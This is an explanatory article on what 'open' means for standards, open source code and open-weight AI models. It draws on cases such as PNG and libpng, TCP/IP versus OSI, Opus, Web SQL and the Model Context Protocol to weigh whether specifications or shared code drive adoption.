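# Open standards, open source implementations and the openness of AI models

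## What open standards, open source code and open-weight models are

An open standard is a published specification that anyone may implement. It might define how programs arrange the bytes of an image file or how two computers exchange a web page. Open source software is code that anyone may use, study, change and share. The two have spread together since the 1990s, and the basic protocols of the internet and the web now exist as both published specifications and open source code.

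Since 2023 people have also used "open" to describe AI models. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and other companies let anyone download the weights of some of their language models. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how a model turns an input into an output. Supporters of these releases often appeal to the success of open software. Critics answer that weights are too unlike source code for this comparison. Whether the comparison holds depends largely on what developers release in each case.

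### The PNG format, the libpng code and an image viewer

PNG (Portable Network Graphics) is an image format. Thomas Boutell and Tom Lane wrote the original specification with help from many others. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards, released it as its first "Recommendation" on 1 October 1996, according to libpng's *Portable Network Graphics (PNG) Specification and Extensions*. A Recommendation is a finished W3C standard. The current edition, *Portable Network Graphics (PNG) Specification (Third Edition)* (Adler, Boutell and colleagues, June 2025), describes PNG as a "patent-free replacement for GIF", an older image format.

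The PNG specification is a long list of rules about bytes. Under one rule, a program that writes a PNG file calculates a check value from the data and stores it in the file. A program that reads the file repeats the calculation, and if the two values differ, the file has been corrupted since it was written. Adler and colleagues list twelve design goals, including that every conforming reader should be able to open every conforming file and that developers should find the standard easy to implement. They deliberately leave some choices to developers, such as how an application passes an image to the encoder or gets one back from the decoder.

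A specification is only a document, so opening a PNG picture also requires code. The best-known code for PNG is libpng, which its developers describe as the format's official reference library. A library is code that other programs include, rather than a program people run directly. According to the libpng manual, the developers wrote the library as a companion to the specification, to reduce the work of supporting PNG in applications, and their ultimate goal is for libpng to promote the format "in whatever way possible".

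An image viewer is separate from both the PNG standard and libpng. It has windows, menus and a print button, and when the user opens a PNG file, it may use libpng to decode the file and then display the image. The company that makes the viewer can sell it and keep the rest of its code secret.

Faults show why it helps to distinguish the three. In February 2026 libpng's developers fixed a serious memory error that had been in their code for about three decades. Valid PNG files could trigger it, but only in the rare programs that use the library to reduce the number of colours in an image. The specification was correct and did not need revising, but makers of affected products needed a new copy of the library. A viewer built on somebody else's PNG code would not have had this bug. A standard can also include features that an implementation lacks. The 2025 edition of the PNG standard covers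 animated images, but when the February fix came out, libpng's developers were still holding back animation support for a later version.

### What makes a standard open

*Open Standards, Open Source* (Wheeler, 2006) defines an open standard as one that is publicly defined and that anyone can implement, with no discrimination in who may help define it or use it. Most people in the field would recognise this definition. PNG meets it, and the Library of Congress' *Sustainability of Digital Formats* lists PNG as an open standard.

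The disagreement is about whether a standard still counts as open if a company charges for the use of a patent needed to follow it. When a standard requires a patented technique, nobody can follow the standard without the patent owner's permission.

Members of the group that produces a W3C Recommendation commit to license any patents needed to implement it without royalties. The British government's *Open Standards principles* also require a royalty-free licence, which the owner cannot revoke unless the user breaches its conditions. The licence terms must suit both open source and proprietary products.

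Telecommunications bodies define open standards differently. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, describes all its standards as open, yet its rules allow a patent holder either to waive its rights or to promise to negotiate licences on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Under a joint resolution of several standards organisations, which the ITU hosts, a standard counts as open if patent holders license on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" (FRAND) terms. Under this definition, patent holders may license for free but do not have to, and the standards document itself may be sold at a reasonable price.

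The European Commission required royalty-free terms in 2004, but a later version of its guidance also accepted FRAND terms. In Silicon UK's *European Commission Pushes e-Government Openness*, a vice president of the open source company Red Hat blamed the change on "heavy lobbying by vested proprietary technology interests". *EIF Underlying principle 2*, part of the Commission's framework for connecting public services, contains a compromise. It calls for FRAND terms that allow both proprietary and open source implementations, "preferably on a royalty-free basis". In *New European Interoperability Framework calls on public sector to contribute*, a review of the framework's 2017 revision for the Free Software Foundation Europe, Malaja (2017) welcomed several improvements but found that the Commission had not done enough about the risks of FRAND policies for free software.

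Those risks come from how open source code is distributed. A phone manufacturer can pay a patent holder a set amount for each phone it sells, but a project that gives its code away cannot count the copies, because anyone who downloads one may pass it on. Somebody would have to pay for all of those copies, or each recipient would have to negotiate a licence. *Open Source Software reference implementations for standards* (Gamalielsson, Lundell and colleagues, 2024) cites legal experts who consider commonly used FRAND licences incompatible with open source because the person who obtains the licence has no right to extend it to later recipients. The paper adds that for some standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a developer may find it impossible to find out the patent terms.

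Open source licences, by contrast, restrict royalties. Under two of the ten criteria in the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006), a licence may not demand a royalty when someone sells the software as part of a larger collection, and the rights attached to the software must apply to every recipient without a further licence. These criteria bind the author of the code but not an outside patent holder, so a program can have a compliant open source licence and still be one that nobody may lawfully run without paying a third party. Some licences prevent this when the patent holder also distributes the software. Version 2 of the GNU General Public License, one of the most widely used, bars a patent holder from distributing code under it while collecting patent royalties from the recipients.

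A FRAND promise can still be compatible with open source if the patent holder charges nothing and lets everyone who receives the code use the patent. But a FRAND policy leaves that choice to the patent holder, and a developer would probably want to know the terms before spending a year on an implementation.

### What makes code open source

Programmers write source code in a language that people can read. A program called a compiler translates it into machine instructions that a computer can execute. These instructions are very hard for people to follow, so a company that ships only the compiled form gives its customers a program they can run but cannot easily understand or change.

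In the 1980s the free software movement objected to this on moral grounds. The Free Software Foundation's *What is Free Software?* defines free software by four freedoms:

- to run the program as one wishes, for any purpose;
- to study how it works and change it;
- to pass on copies;
- to pass on one's own modified versions.

"Free" refers to liberty, so a seller may charge for a copy. But the Free Software Foundation regards a program as nonfree if users have to pay to exercise one of the freedoms. The term "open source" came later. According to *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025), its promoters wanted the same practices without a political stance that put companies off, and in 1998 they founded the Open Source Initiative to maintain a definition and approve licences. The two camps still disagree about philosophy, but nearly all open source programs are also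 free software.

Both definitions specify what counts as source code, which matters a great deal for AI. The Open Source Initiative requires "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program", meaning whatever the developers themselves edit when they change it. This rules out the half-processed output of other tools, and it stops anyone from meeting the requirement with code deliberately scrambled to be unusable. The Initiative's definition also bars licences that exclude a group of people or a field of use, such as business or genetic research.

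libpng passes easily. Under libpng's *COPYRIGHT NOTICE, DISCLAIMER, and LICENSE*, anyone may use, copy, modify and distribute the code for any purpose without a fee, provided they do not misrepresent where it came from, mark their altered versions as altered and leave the notice in place. Other licences, which lawyers call copyleft, go further and oblige anyone who distributes a modified version to grant its recipients the same freedoms.

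An open source program doesn't necessarily have any special standing in relation to a standard, but a reference implementation does. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in *Reference Implementation*, defines it as an implementation "to be used as a definitive interpretation for the requirements in that standard". Developers can use it to show that the standard is workable, to check their test tools, and to see whether other programs work together. It doesn't have to be good enough to sell. Gamalielsson and colleagues collected 24 standards that have open source implementations and found that only a minority of the programs were called reference implementations.

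The usual way to check any other program is a conformance test, which, according to NIST, looks for differences between what an implementation does and what the specification requires. Standards bodies also look for independent implementations, which programmers write from the specification without reusing anyone else's code. If two teams have never seen each other's work and their programs can read each other's files, the specification is probably clear enough. Under the W3C's charter for the PNG group, a new edition is expected to have at least two independent implementations of every feature before it can advance.

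### How a language model is made and what a release hands over

To make a language model, developers gather and filter an enormous collection of text, then use a program to split it into tokens, short pieces of text that each have a number. They choose an architecture, the fixed arrangement of calculations applied to the tokens, and set its weights to random numbers. A training program then feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an immense number of times. Developers usually then do shorter rounds of training on selected examples, so that the model answers questions helpfully and declines certain requests.

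Training produces a file of weights, which for a large model contains many billions of numbers. Using the weights requires a separate program, the inference code, which loads them, runs the user's text through the architecture and produces a reply one token at a time. The Open Source Initiative uses "model" to mean the architecture, the weights and the inference code together. This definition excludes the data and the training code that the developers used to produce the weights.

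A developer can publish all, some or none of an AI model's components. With a closed model, people send their inputs to a service run by the developer or a licensed host and don't get a copy of the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. A fully open model also comes with its training data, training code and documentation.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
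|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and inference code | No | Usually | Yes |
| Training code | No | Seldom in full | Yes |
| Training data | No | Seldom | Yes |
| Documentation of the training | As much as the developer chooses | As much as the developer chooses | Yes |
| What a recipient can do | Send inputs and receive outputs | Run, copy and fine-tune the model on their own machines | All of that, and also inspect and repeat the training, given enough computing power |

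Fine-tuning, in the last row, means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour. It is the main reason weights are worth having. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that the weights are the result of a very expensive process, and that anyone who has them can adapt that result without paying for the process again. But they cannot rebuild the model from scratch without the data and training code. Özcan and colleagues complain that developers often call a release "open" when they have shared little more than the weights.

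"Open-weight" means that people can download a model's weights, but the licence determines what they may do with them. Meta released the weights and inference code of its LLaMa model in February 2023, and many people called it open source. The Open Source Initiative objected that the licence restricted commercial use (Young, 2026, *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*). DeepSeek and Alibaba later released models on looser terms. Some developers use what Paris and colleagues describe as "responsible AI" licences, which forbid particular uses in order to prevent misuse. An open source software licence could not include such terms, because it may not exclude fields of use.

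A file of model weights resembles a compiled program in that a machine generated it from other material and no one can read it line by line. But developers modify weights directly, by fine-tuning, whereas few programmers would choose to edit machine instructions. It is therefore not obvious whether weights count as source code under the "preferred form" test, which defines source code as the form in which a programmer would prefer to modify a program. In 2024, the Open Source Initiative decided that open source AI must include the weights, the complete code and detailed information about the training data. Critics dispute its decision not to require all of the data itself.

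Open-weight models resemble open standards even less than they resemble open source code. A company that dislikes the libpng library can write its own PNG code from the specification and test whether it conforms. Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, has no specification that would let a second laboratory build another Qwen and check that the two match. Even a laboratory that followed the same training recipe on different data would get different weights and a model that behaved differently.

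### Five arguments for openness in software

Wheeler's essay contains most of the case for open software, and the PNG example supplies the rest. Supporters of open software make five arguments.

1. Openness spreads adoption. People can download a free program and try it at once, and its low cost also pushes down the price of competing products, so more of them take up the standard behind it.
2. Outsiders can improve the work. Anyone who wants a feature can write it or hire someone who will, and anyone who dislikes where a project is going can copy the code and start a rival version, known as a fork.
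3. Outsiders can find faults. Code that anyone can read exposes its own errors to more people than the original team, and it also brings to light places where the specification is unclear or needlessly hard to follow.
4. Openness shares costs. Companies that all need the same component can rely on one common version, as the makers of image viewers can with libpng, and spend their money on the parts that set their products apart.
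5. Openness frees users from dependence on one supplier. A customer whose files follow an open standard can move to another program, and a customer who runs open source code can keep the program and find someone else to support it.

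## Whether the specification or the code drives adoption

PNG had a free specification and a free library almost from the start, so its success doesn't show which of the two persuaded developers to support the format. The question matters to anyone promoting a new standard with limited money, who could pay for a more precise specification, write and give away a program, or try to win over a few large customers. People who work on standards disagree about which of these does the most to spread a standard.

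### Three views of how standards spread

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's main technical standards, relies on written specifications but wants evidence that they work. Under a rule from 1992, a specification could become a "draft standard" once it had at least two independent implementations that worked with each other. The IETF's 1996 rules added that the two had to come from different codebases, and guidance from 2009 recommends that different people at different organisations write them, as Gamalielsson and colleagues recount. The W3C applies a similar rule to PNG and its other standards.

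A rule that requires two independently written programs to work together tests whether a specification is clear to people other than its authors, who already know what they meant. If the programs fail to work together, their developers have found an ambiguity while few people depend on the standard. Two programs built on the same code would work together even if the document were wrong, so their success wouldn't be evidence that it is right. The rule also gives customers a choice of suppliers and shows that a company unhappy with the existing code can write its own.

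Other people think shared code is the real standard and the document is secondary. The researcher Rishab Ghosh, whom Gamalielsson and colleagues quote, argued in 2005 that a formal specification is not enough for most software standards and that implementations may differ in practice. A reference implementation can fill the gaps and perhaps replace the document. If its code is open source, any company can copy it without paying, and Ghosh thought this could have the same economic effect as an open standard. For example, the open source program that runs Perl 5 code defines that programming language in practice.

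*Open Source Standardization* (West and Dedrick, 2001), a study of how the Linux operating system spread, describes the programmer Eric Raymond's comparison of Linux to a bazaar. Anyone may offer a change, and feedback from thousands of users determines which changes the project keeps. Applied to standards, this suggests that a committee can only guess at problems that users will discover by running the code.

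By 2016 the lawyer Andrew Updegrove, who had written about standards for more than a decade, thought the industry had largely adopted this approach. In the Linux Foundation's *Open Standards, Move Over* (2016), Updegrove reported that large technology companies were using shared code to solve problems they had once solved with standards. Where they still needed a standard, they wrote the code first. According to Updegrove, they got products to market faster, spent less on development and needed fewer standards. The evidence was informal: fewer news stories about open standards, fewer new standards consortia, and companies that didn't replace retiring heads of standards.

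There is also a legal argument for starting with code. Vetter (2007), in *Open Source Licensing and Scattering Opportunism in Software Standards*, points out that when a standard is only a document, each company can implement it in secret and alter it to its own advantage. A copyleft licence makes this harder, because competitors can see and use the changes in any version that a company distributes. Vetter suggests that standards bodies could sometimes go "direct to code" and issue a program as the standard.

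West and Dedrick focus on the sponsor, the company or agency that backs a standard. People choose an operating system largely for the software that runs on it, so a sponsor can use low prices and other incentives to attract early users. Those users attract software developers, whose programs attract more users. But a sponsor that wants its standard to spread has to give up some control over it. IBM let Microsoft and Intel sell the main components of its personal computer to rivals. The design became the industry standard, but IBM failed to profit from it. Apple kept control of its system and had fewer users. Microsoft and Intel did best by each controlling one component and encouraging competition in the others.

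On this account, open source developers take the same trade furthest, giving up all control to gain as many users as possible. They may still need sponsors, because West and Dedrick considered the support of established companies vital for reassuring business customers. In December 2000, IBM promised to spend $1 billion on Linux over the following year.

### A numerical example

An example shows how these views fit together. Suppose that each new adopter of a protocol gains 5 for every existing adopter it can exchange data with. A company that builds its own implementation from the specification spends 100, so it breaks even once 20 others have joined. If the company can reuse free code, it spends only 15 on adapting and testing it, and it breaks even after 3 others. In general, the number of existing adopters a company needs to break even is its cost of joining divided by the gain per existing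 adopter.

| Existing adopters | Gain from joining | Net result when building from the specification | Net result when reusing free code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −100 | −15 |
| 3 | 15 | −85 | 0 |
| 10 | 50 | −50 | +35 |
| 20 | 100 | 0 | +85 |
| 30 | 150 | +50 | +135 |

Some adopters still have to join below the threshold, at a loss. If everyone builds from the specification, the first adopter loses 100, the second loses 95, and so on down to the twentieth, who loses 5, for a total of 1,050. If the first adopter instead spends 100 and gives its code away, the second loses 10, the third loses 5 and the fourth breaks even. The losses then total 115, including the first adopter's 100. A sponsor that wanted to start the network by compensating the early adopters would need about nine times as much money without free code.

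Free code can't overcome every disadvantage, though. It saves each newcomer 85, as much as they would gain from 17 more existing adopters. If two networks were otherwise equal, newcomers would prefer the one with free code unless its rival had over 17 more adopters, but an established rival often leads by much more than that. Linux had about 27% of the market for server operating systems in 2000, by units shipped, according to figures that West and Dedrick cite. On desktop and notebook computers, where its code was also free, it had about 1%, against 92% for Windows. West and Dedrick attribute Windows' position to its huge library of programs and the ease of sharing files with other Windows users.

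The example leaves out differences among adopters, patent fees that can add to either cost, and the fact that some companies join early because they expect others to follow. A large customer's promise to buy compatible products might therefore have the same effect as a subsidy, even before the customer spends anything.

### TCP/IP against OSI

TCP/IP is the set of protocols that carries data across the internet. In the 1980s it had an official rival, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a comprehensive set of networking standards that ISO and other formal bodies were developing. IEEE Spectrum's *OSI*, a history of the project, says the internet as people know it would never have appeared if OSI had gone according to plan.

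OSI had far more government support than TCP/IP. Nearly every government opposed adopting the internet and saw it as a non-standard American technology, according to Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015). The encyclopedia article *Protocol Wars* lists France, West Germany, the United Kingdom, the European Economic Community and the US Department of Commerce among the authorities that required compliance with OSI. Even the US Department of Defense, whose research agency had funded TCP/IP, planned to switch to OSI.

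But TCP/IP had working code and users. The Defense Department adopted it as a standard in 1980. Its research agency, ARPA, paid for an implementation in BSD, a version of the Unix operating system from the University of California, Berkeley. In 1983 the agency's network, the ARPANET, switched to TCP/IP, and Berkeley released a version of BSD that supported it. Many university computer science departments preferred BSD. Sun Microsystems, co-founded by a former BSD programmer, sold workstations that ran a system derived from BSD.

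In *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, a set of case studies for the Internet Architecture Board, Thaler and Aboba (2008) conclude that this implementation led many others to adopt the Internet Protocol (IP) and was ultimately decisive. They add that free code often matters more than any technical consideration.

At first, the Berkeley code was not free in the modern sense. According to *Networking, Release 1*, part of McKusick's *Twenty Years of Berkeley Unix* (1999), everyone who wanted BSD had to get a source licence from AT&T, which owned the original Unix. AT&T kept raising the price, a problem for companies that wanted only the networking code. Berkeley then released that code separately. Karels and McKusick, in *BSD Networking Software, Release #1*, announced that anyone could redistribute it without a licence from AT&T or Berkeley, although Berkeley charged $400 for the release.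 The Online Archive of California dates this release to 1989, six years after the ARPANET switched to TCP/IP. Freely redistributable code therefore can't explain TCP/IP's early growth, though it probably helped the protocols spread from universities to commercial products.

Free code did not get OSI widely adopted either. UC Berkeley's notes for its second networking release, in 1991, list OSI support as a major addition, and companies could use the code in their products. By then TCP/IP had a large lead, which the network engineer Noel Chiappa called "really a Big Deal". In a reply to *OSI*, Chiappa (2013) argues that a communication network is worth more when it reaches more people, an assumption also used in the numerical example.

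Sponsors mattered to both TCP/IP and OSI. ARPA paid for an implementation of TCP/IP, which the military then used, while the governments that favoured OSI required their agencies to buy products that conformed to standards still in development. Such a requirement can't lower costs until the products exist.

IP and OSI differed in too many ways for their contest to isolate the effect of free code. Thaler and Aboba also compare IP with IPX, a protocol from the networking company Novell. They judge that IPX had the better technical design at first and credit IP's victory to its openness. But IPX had neither an open specification nor open code, and Novell restricted its use, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the code from that of the specification either.

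Timing seems to have decided another case, the contest between RADIUS and TACACS+, two protocols for controlling who may log on to a network. RADIUS had an open specification and open code early on. TACACS+ had a better design in most respects but opened up only later, and RADIUS won.

Two further cases show that openness is neither necessary nor sufficient for adoption. WEP, an early security system for wireless networks, spread widely even though it depended on a secret encryption method and used it badly. It was the only option at the time, and anyone could turn it on for their own network. Inter-domain multicast, a way to send one stream of data to many people across the internet, had an open specification and open code. It failed because every router between the sender and a receiver had to support it, and the companies that ran the routers gained little from doing so. Thaler and Aboba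 conclude that a protocol first has to meet a real need and benefit early adopters. Open code and specifications become important when rival proposals are similar in these respects.

Thaler and Aboba chose these case studies to illustrate their conclusions. *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021) is a statistical study of 155 IETF documents that experts had classified by whether the technology came into wide use. Documents were more likely to succeed if they replaced an earlier specification or required changes only at the two ends of a connection, and less likely if they might require changes across the whole internet. This fits the multicast case well. But McQuistin and colleagues did not include free code among their variables, so their results don't test the claim that it matters.

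### Document formats in Massachusetts

In 2005 Massachusetts decided that its state agencies should save office documents in open formats such as OpenDocument. In *Running code as part of an open standards policy*, Rajiv Shah and Jay Kesan blame the policy's failure on a lack of "running code", meaning several independent implementations that work together. Running code gives users a choice of products, and Shah and Kesan expect the economic and technical benefits of an open standard to come from that choice. They urge governments to require running code in any open standards policy.

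Shah and Kesan's "running code" is very close to the IETF's two-implementations rule and quite different from Ghosh's single shared program, so the Massachusetts case doesn't clearly show that code matters more than specifications. If every agency had used the same free word processor, they could have opened each other's files. They would have depended on one codebase instead of one company, though they could have hired somebody else to maintain it.

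In *IT standards and open source (repeat)*, Riehle distinguishes standards on which companies want to collaborate from those they create only to satisfy politicians or the public. Riehle puts Microsoft's Office formats in the second group, arguing that different programs can share them in theory but not in practice, because Microsoft nearly monopolises the market and has no interest in making sharing possible. Riehle gives no data for this opinion. If Riehle is right, a lack of compatible programs may be a result of market power, and a government that demands running code would need enough buying power to make suppliers produce it. Riehle advises buyers to be wary of any standard without an open source reference implementation.

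### Opus and Web SQL

The IETF and the W3C have both faced the question of whether code can serve as the standard, and they reached opposite results.

Opus is an audio codec, a method for compressing and decompressing sound. The IETF published it as a standard in 2012, and internet calls are among its main uses. The source code of the decoder, which reconstructs the sound, is normative, meaning it is part of what developers must follow. The text mainly explains the code. A decoder performs a long series of exact calculations, which are easier to specify in a programming language than in English.

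Developers can write their own Opus decoders. The standard comes with test files, and a new decoder conforms if its output on them is close enough to the official decoder's. The standard does not prescribe the encoder, which compresses the audio, so developers can improve it as long as conforming decoders can play the result.

Web SQL was a proposal to let websites store data in a database inside the user's browser and search it with SQL, the usual language for databases. Safari, Chrome and Opera all supported it. According to *Web SQL Database* (Hickson, 2010), the W3C stopped work because it needed multiple independent implementations, and everyone interested in implementing the proposal had used SQLite, an open source database. The draft also didn't define exactly which of SQL's many dialects browsers should support, and left that to a later edition.

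Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had refused to support Web SQL. According to Mozilla's *Beyond HTML5*, the best description of SQLite's dialect was SQLite's own manual, and a standard based on that dialect would have exposed websites to any future change in SQLite. Mozilla's developers had seen new versions of SQLite destabilize Firefox extensions. Mozilla and Microsoft instead backed IndexedDB. Firefox might still use SQLite internally to store the data, but websites would not depend on its dialect.

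Many web developers were unhappy with this decision. One replied to Mozilla that a single implementation everyone agreed to use was better than yet another standard. Another pointed out that operating systems shared Berkeley's networking code, and asked whether the world should abandon TCP/IP for that reason. The Berkeley code was indeed widely reused, and even Microsoft had put BSD networking software in its Windows products. But TCP/IP also had specifications from which programmers could write a new implementation, as Linux's developers did. To do the same for Web SQL, they would first have had to work out which features of SQLite were part of it.

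Opus avoided this problem because the IETF published a fixed version of the code and a test for other decoders. SQLite, by contrast, was an outside project whose developers kept changing it for their own reasons. Web SQL also shows that code can be adopted without becoming a standard. Three browsers had adopted the same code, but two other browser makers could still keep it from becoming common to the whole web.

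### A survey of 24 standards

Gamalielsson and colleagues collected 24 standards that cover a wider range of technologies. They chose eight standards bodies, including the IETF, W3C, ISO and ITU, and searched in early 2023 for three standards from each. They found a widely used open source implementation for all 24. Five of these programs, including libpng and the encryption library OpenSSL, have been called reference implementations.

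The perfect score doesn't show how common open source implementations are, because the researchers deliberately chose standards that had at least one. The survey does show that these implementations exist in very different fields, from web pages to power stations, and that most of them don't need official status to become widely used. It can't show that the code caused anyone to adopt the standards.

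Gamalielsson and colleagues relied on what each project claimed to support and did not test conformance. They warn that a program may implement only part of a standard or add features of its own. In their experience, security software such as OpenSSL often includes adjustments to make it work with other popular programs. Developers of a new program may then have to match these adjustments as well as the specification, as people who regard code as the real standard would expect.

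The ITU publishes reference software alongside its H.264 and H.265 video standards, though not under an open source licence. An ITU document that the survey quotes says this software helped outside developers produce open source versions faster, since they could test their programs against it. The ITU has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the explanation is plausible, because a developer whose program produces the wrong picture from a video file can compare each step with a program that gets it right.

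### The costs of a single codebase

When many products depend on one program, its bugs become part of the standard. Suppose a popular library rounds a number incorrectly. Developers of other programs copy the error, because otherwise their results won't match what users already have. If the library's maintainers later correct it, all of those programs become wrong without having changed. In a 2019 report quoted by Gamalielsson and colleagues, Knut Blind and Mirko Boehm conclude that fixing a bug in a reference implementation "essentially changes the standard". This happened with Opus in 2017, when the IETF had to update the standard itself to publish corrections to the normative decoder.

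A shared codebase also means shared security flaws. In 2014, the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL exposed many websites at the same time. An independent implementation will have bugs too, but probably different ones, and when two programs produce different results, somebody has a reason to look for the mistake.

A second implementation is expensive. In the numerical example, a company that writes its own code spends 85 more than one that reuses the free code, and it bears that whole cost even though everybody benefits from the ambiguities it finds. Companies will therefore tend to write too few independent implementations unless a standards body insists on them, and even that may not be enough. The W3C insisted on them for Web SQL, but nobody produced a second implementation.

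Vetter identifies two other risks. Companies may delay adopting a standard while they wait for someone else to write the shared code. A project can also fork, leaving users with incompatible versions. Vetter thinks that forks of open source code do less lasting damage than incompatible secret versions, because anyone can merge a fork's improvements back into the original. That is probably true when the differences are small, but merging gets harder as the versions drift apart and people write software for each of them.

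### When the specification or the code matters most

Free code matters most when a protocol is new, has few users and competes with others of similar value. A newcomer then gains little from the network, so ease of joining matters a great deal. The web began under these conditions. Thaler and Aboba note that HTTP and HTML, the protocol and page format behind websites, first succeeded outside the IETF. They had open server code despite lacking an open maintenance process. The IETF standardised and improved HTTP afterwards. Code can also replace more of the specification when the required behaviour is hard to describe in words, as with the Opus decoder, or when everyone can install corrections quickly.

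A good specification matters more when developers can't share code or don't want to. A manufacturer may need to build a protocol into a chip, where mistakes are hard to fix after the sale. A company may not be able to accept the licence on the existing code. An archive may need to read its files long after the original program has stopped running on any available computer.

Unix is the clearest case of a specification making systems compatible when shared code had not. By the 1980s AT&T's and Berkeley's versions had diverged, and developers often had to alter a program written for one before it would run on the other. In 1981 the engineering association IEEE set up a group to write POSIX, a common specification for the functions that programs could request from the operating system. The US government later required POSIX compatibility for many of its computer purchases, which gave suppliers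 a strong reason to conform. West and Dedrick explain that because POSIX described these functions separately from AT&T's code, outsiders could write a compatible system without AT&T's permission. By the end of 1992 Linus Torvalds and a loose group of volunteers had written one, Linux, which they distributed for free.

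## Open protocols between AI models and other software

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a set of rules for connecting AI applications to other programs and data sources. The AI company Anthropic published it in November 2024 with open source code that implements it. Within a year, Anthropic's main competitors also supported it, even though their models, like Anthropic's Claude, remained closed. MCP is therefore a recent example of how standards spread and of what an open standard can do for people who use closed models.

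### One tool call

When someone asks a language model about today's weather in San Francisco, the application around the model has to fetch the answer from somewhere else. In MCP's vocabulary, the program that supplies it is a server, which may run on the user's own computer or on another company's. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* uses a weather server as its example:

1. The application asks the server which tools it offers.
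2. The server returns a list. One entry has the name "weather_current", a description in plain English and a statement of its inputs: a location, which is compulsory, and units, which default to metric.
3. The application adds this entry to the tools from its other servers and gives the whole list to the model with the user's question.
4. The model produces a request to use "weather_current" for San Francisco, in imperial units.
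5. The application intercepts the request and sends it to the server.
6. The server returns a line of text: 68°F, partly cloudy, with light winds.
7. The application adds this line to the conversation, and the model uses it to write a reply.

MCP prescribes the messages between the application and the server. The application's developers decide how it presents the tools to the model, and the model's developers decide what the model does with them. MCP's creators said in Latent Space's *The Creators of Model Context Protocol* (2025) that people often wrongly think the protocol is about models rather than applications.

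### Connectors for 10 applications and 50 tools

David Soria Parra, who created MCP with Justin Spahr-Summers at Anthropic, said in Stack Overflow's *No need for Ctrl C when you have MCP* (2026) that the idea came from frustration at copying things in and out of a prompt. Soria Parra wanted to connect several applications to several data sources, and each pair needed its own connector. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool needs only one implementation, so connecting M applications to N tools takes M + N programs instead of M × N.

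| Applications | Tools | Custom connectors | Protocol implementations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 51 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 52 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 60 |

An eleventh application would need 50 more connectors without the protocol and one more implementation with it. These figures exaggerate the saving somewhat, because few applications need every tool and implementing the full protocol can take longer than writing a simple connector. The table also shows why such a protocol is hard to start, since it saves nobody any work while only one application supports it.

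The creators borrowed the approach from the Language Server Protocol, which connects code editors to programs that analyze code in particular programming languages. Before that protocol, one editor might have excellent support for Java and another for C, but neither could use the other's.

### From Anthropic's release to a foundation

Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* announced the specification, software development kits (SDKs), support in the Claude desktop application and a collection of ready-made servers for products such as Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. An SDK is a library that handles the protocol's messages, so developers only have to write the code specific to their own tool. The application, the servers and the free code were all available to the first users on the same day.

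OpenAI adopted Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) in March 2025. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025) found this notable because Anthropic was OpenAI's best-funded start-up rival. Microsoft announced support at about the same time, according to VentureBeat's *The open source Model Context Protocol was just updated*. Google followed within weeks. Neowin's *Google announces support for Anthropic's MCP standard for Gemini models and SDK* reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called MCP "a good protocol" that was quickly becoming an open standard.

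That spring MCP's creators told Latent Space that they wanted any AI laboratory to have a stake in the protocol, but feared that handing it to a standards body would mean "death by committee" in such a fast-moving field. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block set up together. The Agentic AI Foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, but the MCP project announced that its existing maintainers would keep control of technical decisions. By October 2026 the foundation had 305 member organisations, including NIST and Mozilla (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

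The largest revision of the Model Context Protocol came out on 28 July 2026. Under the previous version, an application that used a remote server first opened a session and received an identifier, which it attached to every later request. A company that ran its server on many machines had to route each request to the machine that held the session, or make the machines share their records. In the new version, each request contains everything needed to answer it, so any machine can handle it. The change broke compatibility with older software, but the project released updated development kits in four programming languages on the same day, and developers whose programs had not relied on sessions had less to rewrite.

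### What the download figures count

The project reported over 97 million monthly downloads of its kits in December 2025. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gave a figure of over 400 million, while the project's own announcement the same day gave one close to half a billion. Neither explains what it counted as a download.

These download counts are far larger than the number of developers who use the kits. Many companies test their software automatically after every change and download its components again each time, so one programmer can cause hundreds of downloads in a month. Other packages also include the kits as components, so some downloads go to machines where nobody uses MCP. The fourfold rise probably still reflects real growth in use, unless automatic downloads grew much faster.

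Counts of servers need similar care. In December 2025 the project reported 10,000 "active" servers, while the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) described more than 10,000 as "published", a much weaker claim. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) collected 17,630 entries from six online catalogues and discarded more than half, including placeholders, inactive copies and projects without working code. About a fifth of the remaining 8,060 servers had gone more than a year without an update. Anthropic's more selective directory for Claude listed just over 950 servers in July 2026.

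### How tests tie the code to the specification

To change the Model Context Protocol, a developer writes a proposal and finds a working group to sponsor it. The protocol's *SEP Guidelines* require a working prototype before the core maintainers vote, and more than half of them must vote in favour. Since 2026, a proposal that changes behaviour another program could observe can't become final until somebody has written a matching conformance test and the proposal's reference implementation passes it. A separate file lists every "must" and "should" in the proposal and pairs each with a test or a reason for not testing it.

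A reference implementation shows that a feature is possible, but the Model Context Protocol project found it insufficient because it is only one valid reading of the specification. An implementation in TypeScript also doesn't show a Rust developer whether their own code is correct, but a test does. If a test contradicts the specification, the maintainers treat the test as wrong, whereas for the Opus audio codec the decoder's code takes priority over the text.

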